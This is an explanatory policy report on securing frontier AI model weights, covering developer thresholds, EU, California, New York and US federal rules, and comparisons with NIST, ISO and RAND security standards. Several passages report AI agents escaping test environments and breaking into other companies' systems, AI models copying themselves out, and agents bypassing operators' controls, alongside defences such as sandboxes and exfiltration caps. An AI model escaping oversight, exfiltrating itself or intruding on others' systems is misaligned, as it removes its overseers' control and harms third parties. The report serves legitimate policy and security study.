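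Anthropic's measure also has a weakness as a trigger for security. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This rule makes sense for predicting runaway acceleration but less sense for guarding against theft, because anyone who steals such a model gets all of its help with research, whatever is slowing down the developer.

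The recommended level, SL4, may also be too low. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even users backed by top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. SL4 is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would clearly be a top priority. Anthropic asks developers to plan for the strongest plausible attacker, which leaves some room for judgment. It would not treat rivals that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime as threats to one another's weights, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to join such a regime.

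METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) examines the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. It agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but calls the report's evidence "inadequate" to establish this. METR's confidence rested partly on information that appeared after the model's release, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer that has to choose a level of security before release doesn't have that information.

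The judgement has since become harder. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's report of August 2026 again concluded that progress had not doubled, but with less confidence than before. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section on tests for High ability in AI self-improvement. It also has sections on the Critical level for biology and cybersecurity, but no Critical-level section for self-improvement.

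### When the threshold arrives first

If the necessary protection takes *L* months to build, the developer has to start at least *L* months before a model crosses the threshold. A developer that starts only when a test shows the model has crossed it will finish *L* months too late.

Anthropic's abandoned margin shows how much warning a developer might get. With ninefold growth a year, a sixfold increase in effective compute takes

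12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 9.8 months

RAND estimates that SL3 takes six to 12 months to prepare, so a margin of ten months might be enough. If AI then doubles the pace of progress, the same margin lasts less than five months, which leaves developers less time to prepare as models become more dangerous. No margin of this size would be enough for SL5, which takes years to prepare.

OpenAI's rule stops further development, but the checkpoint that triggered the halt already exists, and a thief can copy it during the pause. The developer would also have to delete spare copies, cut access to the rest and perhaps take the model off its general research systems until better protection was ready.

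It is better to start preparing before a model crosses a threshold. By the time a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the company intends to have made significant progress on the large security investments that its Critical level would require. It also plans to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have less demanding requirements. At an earlier security threshold, developers could begin purchases that take a long time, such as a protected site or chips with stronger confidential computing, and leave disruptive working rules until later.

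### Would a rival get there anyway?

A sceptic could argue that stricter security achieves very little. Anyone can download open-weight models, and if those trail the frontier by only months, a thief who steals a frontier model gains only a short head start. Rivals can also imitate a leading model through distillation, without access to its weights.

The companies already accept part of this objection in their policies. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's decision to leave insiders out of ASL-3 rested on a similar judgement about how much theft would add to the risk. If an equally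 capable model is free to download, strict weight security protects the company's investment more than the public.

But a few months can matter a great deal. If a stolen model doubles the speed of the thief's research and no open model matches it for eight months, the thief makes 16 months of progress in that time. Early access also helps defenders. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people working on defence, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. But a thief with the weights could start attacking immediately.

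Distillation is also a limited substitute for theft. Outsiders can't collect answers from a model that its developer uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous one. With other models, they see only the answers the model gives, and they have to pay for a training run. The developer can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its ASL-2 models from distillation because those models were not yet dangerous enough, but it said that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. A trigger for those models should therefore require tighter control over who can collect answers on a large scale, as well as who can copy the model file.

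The objection is strongest when the rival model already exists and anyone can test it. A forecast that somebody will release one next year is a much weaker reason to relax security, because the forecast may be wrong and a developer can't retrieve stolen weights. OpenAI sensibly requires confirmation that another developer has already released such a model.

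## What does the law require of developers?

The European Union requires companies with the most advanced models to secure them. California requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. No US federal law specifically requires a developer to protect its weights.

### The EU's duty and the compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for such a model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The Act does not define "adequate". Its preamble extends the protection along the model's whole lifecycle "if appropriate" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital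 115*).

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. A model with a trillion weights and the same data takes 1.2 × 10²⁶. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and then only those count towards *N*.

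The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's security rules for these models expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold for applying the rules might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, letting companies quickly contest the presumption that a model is covered, or adding criteria based on capabilities.

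Any fixed threshold also misses more dangerous models as algorithms improve. Such models would fall below the American thresholds first, because California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. It wrote that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

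### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail what adequate protection might involve. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show this by other means.

A company that signs the Code's security chapter must define a Security Goal that lists the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code does not name foreign states, but a company that expects one to try to steal its model would have to include that state.

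Under the Code, insiders include senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that might copy themselves out. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop, which seems to conflict with this. Because Anthropic has signed the Code, it would need either a broader security goal for the EU or a good argument that its narrower one is enough.

The Code then lists measures for meeting the goal:

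| Problem | Measures |
|---|---|
| Outsiders getting into the network | Multi-factor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Someone copying stored weights | A register of every device and location that holds them, encryption with at least 256-bit security, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Theft while the weights are in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", limits on output, few people with direct access |
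| Dishonest or compromised staff | Background checks on employees and contractors with access, training, periodic integrity tests |
| Models copying themselves | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines |
| Sabotage of training | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |
| Faults that the company has missed | Attacks by test teams, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |

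A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also introduce measures in stages as its models become more capable.

Some developers could avoid the Code's requirement for independent testing. The Code calls for outside security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer with a large security team could argue that it doesn't need them. The Code also calls for frequent attacks by test teams, but the company's own staff can carry them out.

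Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how far they align with relevant guidance, such as RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The AI Office therefore gets details that the public does not, and can compare companies. But a developer that only uses a model internally may never have to write one.

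### Models weaker than an open one

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. A model that equals the best open one is not exempt.

The Code does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. A single dangerous ability can make a model worth stealing, so a cautious developer would claim the exemption only if the open model were better at everything that could cause serious harm. The developer would also need to compare the right version of its model, because the Code compares single versions and an internal version that never refuses may be much more dangerous than the one customers use.

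The exemption applies only to the Code. Article 55 has no similar exception, so a company that left an exempt model unprotected could still have to argue that its security was adequate. For other models, the security commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so retired models need protection too.

### Who has signed, and what the EU can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, but they must still comply with the AI Act if they provide a model with systemic risk in the EU.

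The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could only start enforcing them a year later. It can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

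The first use of these powers concerns AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, rather than stolen weights. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and received their replies on November 24, 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

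The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

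Article 55 partly supports the Commission's position, because it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale. No court has decided whether the duties apply before release. The answer matters a great deal for weight security, since an unreleased model is often the one most worth stealing. If everything before release were exempt, the duty to secure a model would not cover the period when stealing it would give a thief the longest head start.

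### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws put most duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws differ in where they apply. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York and excludes academic institutions. SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California, so Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that it may also cover companies based elsewhere.

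Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must cover how the company protects "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This should include models that customers can use online but can't download, because their weights remain unreleased. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must update the framework at least once a year.

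Neither state prescribes particular security controls such as encryption or two-party authorisation, but California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises that two people must approve any export of weights and then lets one person export them alone, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters the biggest companies more than the fine does.

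California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

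New York's law was originally stricter. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed unauthorised access to weights among the events a developer might have to report. The 72-hour deadline could start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

Hochul signed on the condition that the legislature amend the law. The amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, brought key definitions closer to California's. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that takes three weeks to make that determination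 could report later in New York than in California.

According to IRMI, an incident report in New York must give the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Davis Polk notes that this office may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue under the law.

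### Federal rules in the United States

The US government came closest to a binding federal rule on weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send certain weights to many countries. It covered non-public weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The rule mainly limited where weights could go, so a developer could have kept them on poorly protected servers in the United States with little risk of breaking it.

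Defence contracts create binding security duties, mainly to protect the government's information. A contractor that holds sensitive unclassified defence information must follow NIST's rules for it and report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. These duties would affect model weights if the weights contained such information or were stored on systems that hold it. In the defence policy act for 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft and insiders. These requirements would bind only companies that want Pentagon contracts.

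Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers to voluntarily give it access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. It commits the government to protecting participating companies against leaks, but leaves the safeguards for their model weights to be worked out later. The government finished its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

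On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, independent external assessments, and oversight by a board committee. The commitments quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* focus on what models might do, such as hacking into other systems, rather than on who might steal them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism.

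NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices that autumn for incidents during AI training and testing. The practices cover AI agents that bypass their operators' controls without being told to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under the practices, developers should stop the behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before agents resume work, and notify the government. These steps would help if a model copied its own weights, but the practices were not written for the theft of weights by people.

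Congress has not agreed on a law. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the same week, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Duball reports that by the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson was calling an earlier set of proposals from a House task force obsolete and consensus "elusive".

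A stricter proposal followed in November. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for federal hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards, like the levels for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Government agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. Executives, who also have to worry about revenue, would no longer choose the safeguards. Six months is very little time to define the hazard levels, given how much experts disagree about the highest levels of security.

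### An intruder copies part of a model

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027, that an intruder has copied 30% of the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has been hurt. The model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer has signed the EU's Code, earns €2 billion a year and already sells other models in Europe and the United States.

| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline | What can follow |
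|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the Act covers the unreleased model | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | March 6 | An investigation and a fine of up to €60 million if the developer broke the Act |
| California | Nobody, because there was no death or injury | None yet | Up to $1 million per violation if the developer did not follow its own framework |
| New York | Probably nobody, for the same reason | None yet | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the law |
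| US federal rules | Nobody specifically because of the weights. The Pentagon, if the breach also affected its information | 72 hours for the Pentagon | Possible consequences under the contract |

The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights. It sets no minimum for how much of the weights file must be taken, and a reasonable suspicion of a breach is enough to trigger the deadline. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

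The developer might dispute even this. The Code's deadline applies when the involvement of a company's model led to the breach "directly or indirectly", which describes a model's escape better than a human's break-in. The developer could also argue that the Act does not yet apply to an unreleased model. On the Commission official's account, that might depend on whether the theft affected the EU market, which may still be unknown after five days.

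The American position is harder to defend. Suppose the thief returns and steals the other 70%, and a year later a terrorist group uses the model to make a weapon. California's reporting duty would begin only once the developer discovered that the theft had led to deaths or injuries, and that link might be impossible to prove. By then it would be too late to warn other developers about the method of attack or to help find the thief.

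If companies had to report confidentially within a few days whenever a substantial part of the weights left the company, the authorities would have a chance to act before anyone was hurt. There are reasons for a narrow duty, but they only justify excluding minor events and making reporting secure. If companies had to report every unauthorised access, state officials would receive many reports of harmless mistakes, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. A report about an unfixed flaw is also valuable to spies, and a state emergency office may not be well prepared to protect it.

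General laws still apply to break-ins. The intruder has committed a crime, the developer can ask the FBI for help, and a publicly traded company may have to disclose a serious breach. Victims can also sue. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California law on computer fraud.

### Prescribing measures or demanding an outcome

A law can list the measures that developers must take, or set a required result and let them decide how to achieve it. A list is easier to enforce because an inspector can check, for example, whether stored weights are encrypted. Developers also know in advance what they have to pay for, and they all face the same costs, so complying does not put a careful company at a disadvantage.

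Lists of required security measures age quickly. For example, current AI chips do not fully support confidential computing. If the EU had strictly required it in 2025, developers might have been unable to comply, but leaving it out might have meant amending the rules as soon as better chips arrived. The Code instead asks for it "as appropriate". A list can also encourage companies to buy whatever is on it, even when the money would be better spent elsewhere.

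A law can instead require an outcome, such as being able to stop organised criminals. A developer can then drop a useless measure or adopt one that nobody had thought of when the law was written. But the outcome is hard to verify before a theft happens, and a developer may sincerely believe its security is adequate until someone steals the model. The word "adequate" also means little until a regulator or a court interprets it.

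The EU's Code combines specific measures with objectives. It sets an objective for each measure and lets developers meet it in other ways. The objective matters because a developer could carry out a measure without achieving its purpose. For example, a developer could check its training data for tampering and still miss a well-hidden backdoor, since existing methods are not reliable. The Code's weakness is that each developer writes its own Security Goal. One company may promise to stop a foreign intelligence service while its rival promises much less, and the AI Office then has to argue that the rival should have expected stronger attackers.

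California's approach relies on disclosure. Customers, journalists and employees can compare the published frameworks and complain if a company breaks its promises. But because a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise, it has a reason to make vague ones. For example, saying "We use industry-standard encryption" carries less legal risk than promising that no single person can ever decrypt the weights.

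Regulators could keep most of the flexibility by specifying in law which models must withstand organised criminals and which must withstand states. The law would also require a few basic controls that are unlikely to become outdated, such as a register of every copy of the weights, and leave the choice of other controls to the developer. Independent teams would then test the developer's security by trying to steal the weights. This would cost more than checking documents, and regulators would need staff who can judge the results. The chairs of the Code's security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay for technical experts and much faster hiring.

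## How do these guidelines compare with existing security standards?

When a law requires "adequate" security, developers, regulators and courts would naturally look to published security standards to decide what that means. Most of the safeguards in the guidelines for AI developers come from these standards, which organisations have used for decades to protect bank records, defence plans and intelligence. The guidelines differ mainly in which safeguards are essential and how strictly developers should apply them, but they also cover a few problems that nobody had in mind when the older standards were written.

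### Certificates and audits

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report because customers ask for one before signing a contract. ISO 27001 is an international standard for a management system, the process a company uses to decide what information to protect, assess the risks, choose safeguards and check that they work. An accredited certification company audits this process. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the provider can add subjects such as confidentiality and availability. The more thorough type of report covers how well the controls worked over several months.

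Both standards leave many decisions to the company. For example, a developer could obtain an ISO 27001 certificate for the systems that serve its customers while excluding the research cluster that holds its newest weights from the audit. Neither standard specifies what kind of attacker the controls must stop. A certificate is useful evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but it does not show that the company could prevent ten professional criminals from stealing a model.

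NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is looser still. It lists desirable outcomes under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and each organisation decides how far to go under each. NIST issues no certificate for it. RAND warns that this flexibility can lead organisations to "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. That may be fine for a firm that risks mainly its own money, but it is a problem when a breach could harm the rest of society.

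### NIST's catalogue and the standards around it

US federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). An agency first rates how much harm would follow if a system's information leaked, if someone altered it, or if the system stopped working. The highest rating determines whether the system gets the Low, Moderate or High baseline. The High baseline, for systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects, contains 370 of the SP 800-53 controls.

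NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a failure could do, whereas RAND's levels depend on who might attack. An air traffic control system and the weights of a frontier model might both rate High on NIST's scale, but a foreign intelligence service has much more reason to copy the weights.

Several other standards draw on the catalogue. SP 800-171 is a shorter list for private contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and SP 800-172 adds protections against skilled and persistent attackers. The Pentagon checks its suppliers against these lists through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 from SP 800-172.

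FedRAMP is the approval scheme for cloud services that federal agencies use, and FedRAMP High is its strictest tier. The Pentagon uses Impact Level 6 (IL6) for cloud systems that hold secret military information. According to *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online list of controls for SL5, IL6 combines FedRAMP High with rules for national security systems, rules for classified information and some additions to FedRAMP. A fixed order of precedence applies where these conflict. The most sensitive intelligence material must stay in rooms that meet ICD 705, a set of rules that the SL5 draft adapts for data centres.

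| Standard | What it protects | Attacker assumed | Who checks | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Whatever information the company puts in scope | None named | Accredited certification company | Not mapped |
| SOC 2 | Customers' data at a service provider | None named | Accounting firm | Not mapped |
| Cybersecurity Framework | The whole organisation | The organisation decides | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | Not mapped |
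| SP 800-53, High baseline | Federal systems whose failure could be catastrophic | None named | The agency, with independent assessors | SL4, by way of FedRAMP High |
| SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 2 | Sensitive unclassified information at contractors | None named | The contractor or an accredited assessor | SL3 |
| SP 800-172 and CMMC Level 3 | The same kind of information in critical programmes | Skilled, persistent groups, including states | Pentagon assessors | SL3 |
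| FedRAMP High | The government's most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud | None named | An accredited assessor and the government | SL4 |
| IL6 | Secret military information in the cloud | Foreign states | The Pentagon | Not mapped, but the SL5 draft builds on it |
| ICD 705 | Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence | Foreign intelligence services | An intelligence agency | SL5 |

The last column shows the level at which each standard appears in RAND's 2024 benchmarks. Meeting a standard does not mean that a company has reached that level. FedRAMP High, for example, is one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds. A developer could have FedRAMP High approval for its cloud service and still fall short of SL2 if its researchers kept copies of the weights on their laptops. At SL4 and SL5, RAND asks only for equivalent controls, so a developer would not need the government's formal approval.

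RAND placed CMMC Level 3 at SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders, although the Pentagon designed Level 3 to counter "advanced persistent threats", a term that usually refers to state hacking groups. The scheme was unfinished at the time, and RAND expected it to be useful against persistent attackers who do not work for a state. A Level 3 certificate is therefore weak evidence that a supplier could protect model weights from a leading intelligence service.

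Another limitation of SP 800-171 for AI developers is that it protects only the confidentiality of information. A developer worried about backdoors would also need controls against tampering. The High baseline has several, including checks for altered software and a requirement to run only authenticated code.

RAND's benchmarks also borrow from standards that each cover one aspect of security. At SL2, a company would follow NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which describes how to write and release software with fewer flaws. For SL1 to SL4, RAND uses the four stages of a "zero trust" model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Under zero trust, systems keep checking users and devices even inside the company's own network.

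### Preventing exfiltration

Control SC-7(10) in NIST SP 800-53 requires an organisation to "Prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test this at intervals it chooses. Developers want almost exactly this protection for their model weights, but the control is not in NIST's High baseline, so an agency could implement all 370 controls in that baseline without it. FedRAMP adds the control to its own High baseline, so a cloud provider at that level should have it.

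NIST's notes on the control suggest software that looks for confidential data in outgoing traffic, checks for unusual volumes, and searches for messages hidden inside other data. Most of these methods require a person or program to recognise a theft. This works fairly well for a list of credit card numbers, because they follow a pattern that a filter can look for. Compressed and encrypted weights are harder to recognise because they look like random noise, as does much legitimate traffic.

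Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's wording in the SL5 draft and add guidance for model weights. The draft's main protection is the hardware cap on outgoing data, which works even if no one recognises a theft. It keeps monitoring and searches for hidden messages as further protection. But the draft gives no figure for the cap and lets the developer decide how often to test. Two developers could set very different caps for similar models, and an auditor would have to judge whether each cap made theft infeasible within an acceptable time.

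RAND was more definite in 2024. For SL4, it suggested that all the connections out of a protected system should together carry no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a model of 1 terabyte, this means 50 gigabytes a year, or

50 × 10⁹ / (365 × 86,400) ≈ 1,600 bytes per second

Even if a tenth of the file were enough for the thief, stealing that much would take two years. But the same cap would let a developer serve only about 4,600 customers who each received ten pages of text a day, too few for a popular chatbot. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and could leave legitimate work largely unaffected, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND acknowledged that choosing the right figure would take more research.

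The SL5 draft understandably gives no number, since a fixed percentage could be too strict for one model and too loose for another. But without a number, the control has much the same weakness as a law that requires "adequate" security. Developers could address this by stating the size of the smallest useful copy of a model, the time a theft should take, and the resulting cap. An auditor could then check the arithmetic and challenge the assumptions.

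### Requiring two people

Control AC-3(2) only requires an organisation to "Enforce dual authorization for" the commands and actions it lists. The High baseline does not include this control. SP 800-172 has a similar requirement, but the Pentagon left it out of the 24 it chose for CMMC Level 3. A defence supplier can therefore pass the scheme's hardest assessment without a general two-person rule for sensitive operations.

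The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues advises developers to require two people's approval for operations on protected models and their encryption keys. At least one approver of any operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, so two newly hired engineers could not approve each other's requests.

The two-person rule does not limit how many people can take part, so RAND also gives headcounts in its SL3 benchmark:

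- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts the output.
- Up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- Up to 20 may make copies.

Each authorised copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. Changes to sensitive code need two approvals, and the developer must prevent anyone from bypassing this, for instance with a command that forces a change through. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so an attacker who has taken over two employees' accounts can't propose and approve a change while both employees are asleep.

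In its notes, NIST also asks organisations to consider the dangers of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. For an AI developer, this suggests that two people should have to approve copying a model or weakening its safeguards, but that one person should be able to stop a suspicious job.

### What the High baseline includes instead

Other parts of the SL5 draft need less change to the baseline. The weight enclave, its most distinctive feature, uses an ordinary High control that requires an organisation to isolate certain parts of a system. The draft specifies that these parts are the machines that read the weights. The High baseline already limits systems to approved software, though the draft applies that rule more strictly.

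The draft differs more from NIST's High baseline on physical security. It uses controls from NIST's catalogue for escorts, entrances with interlocking doors, and shielding against signals that leak from equipment. The High baseline includes none of these three, though it does cover emergency lighting and water damage. The catalogue includes protections against spies in the building, but NIST's standard selection for federal agencies focuses more on keeping the building running.

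This emphasis on continuity can work against secrecy. Contingency planning has 35 controls in the High baseline, second only to access control, which has 46. The contingency planning controls include sending backups to a second storage site, which is sensible for tax records but less so for model weights, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

A developer cannot follow both the High baseline and RAND's SL5 benchmark when managing encryption keys for model weights. The High baseline's control SC-12(1) requires an organisation to keep information available when users lose their keys, which organisations commonly do by storing spare ones. The SL5 benchmark forbids any way to recover a lost key for the weights, so losing the key would mean permanently losing the data encrypted with it. RAND's rule is drastic for such an expensive file, and a developer could reasonably prefer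 to divide a spare key among several custodians. In any case, a developer that adds new controls to the High baseline will also have to remove or rewrite some old ones.

### Guidance written for AI

Guidance written specifically for AI has multiplied since 2023. Some of it is for companies that train models, but a lot of it is for the much larger number of organisations that use them.

The joint guidelines that UK and US agencies published in November 2023 apply to anyone who provides an AI system, including a company that builds a product on another company's model. They cover the system from design to maintenance, and they warn that attackers may steal the weights or reconstruct a model by querying it. But they offer principles rather than controls that an auditor could test, so a frontier developer and a small company with a customer-service chatbot could both follow them and end up with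 very different security.

NIST's secure-development profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A (2024), extends the Secure Software Development Framework to AI models. It is for companies that produce models and companies that build or buy systems based on them. It recommends that model producers monitor their weights continuously and restrict access during development. It also mentions approval by several people and air-gapped environments as options where the risk justifies them, but doesn't specify how much risk would justify them.

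Of NIST's documents, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) comes closest to addressing a frontier developer's concerns. This second draft, from what was then the US AI Safety Institute, is mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It separates unauthorised access, such as a break-in, from unauthorised use, such as a customer's attempt to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts. Before training starts, a developer following it would forecast the model's abilities from those of similar existing models, work out who might misuse them, and then estimate how much a theft would add to the danger.

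If limiting the danger depends on keeping the model secret, the draft recommends that the developer continue only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If the developer learns the risk has increased, it should change its plans or halt development until it has dealt with the problem. This is a strong recommendation for a government document, although it is voluntary. The draft is brief on how to prevent theft. It recommends protection against the removal of large amounts of data, limited access for staff and two-party control, and refers developers to SP 800-53 and other standards for the rest.

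The Frontier Model Forum's brief, also written for developers, recommends that they build on standards they may already meet, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and on voluntary ones such as the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-218A. It suggests independent audits even where no rule requires them. The brief is good evidence of what the member companies consider normal, but much weaker evidence that normal practice is enough, because it does not name the attackers that a company following it should be able to stop.

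Other guides cover weight security as a small part of broader advice. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts for large developers both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an ISO standard on AI risk. Most of its guidance concerns what a model might do, but a section on security covers the weights. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is for policy staff as well as developers and security specialists.

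NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more useful to a bank that installs a chatbot than to the company that trained the chatbot's model. The preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers three tasks: securing AI that an organisation brings into its systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A frontier developer has all of these tasks too, because it uses its own models throughout the company. But the profile focuses on AI in ordinary organisations, so the theft of a frontier model is peripheral to it.

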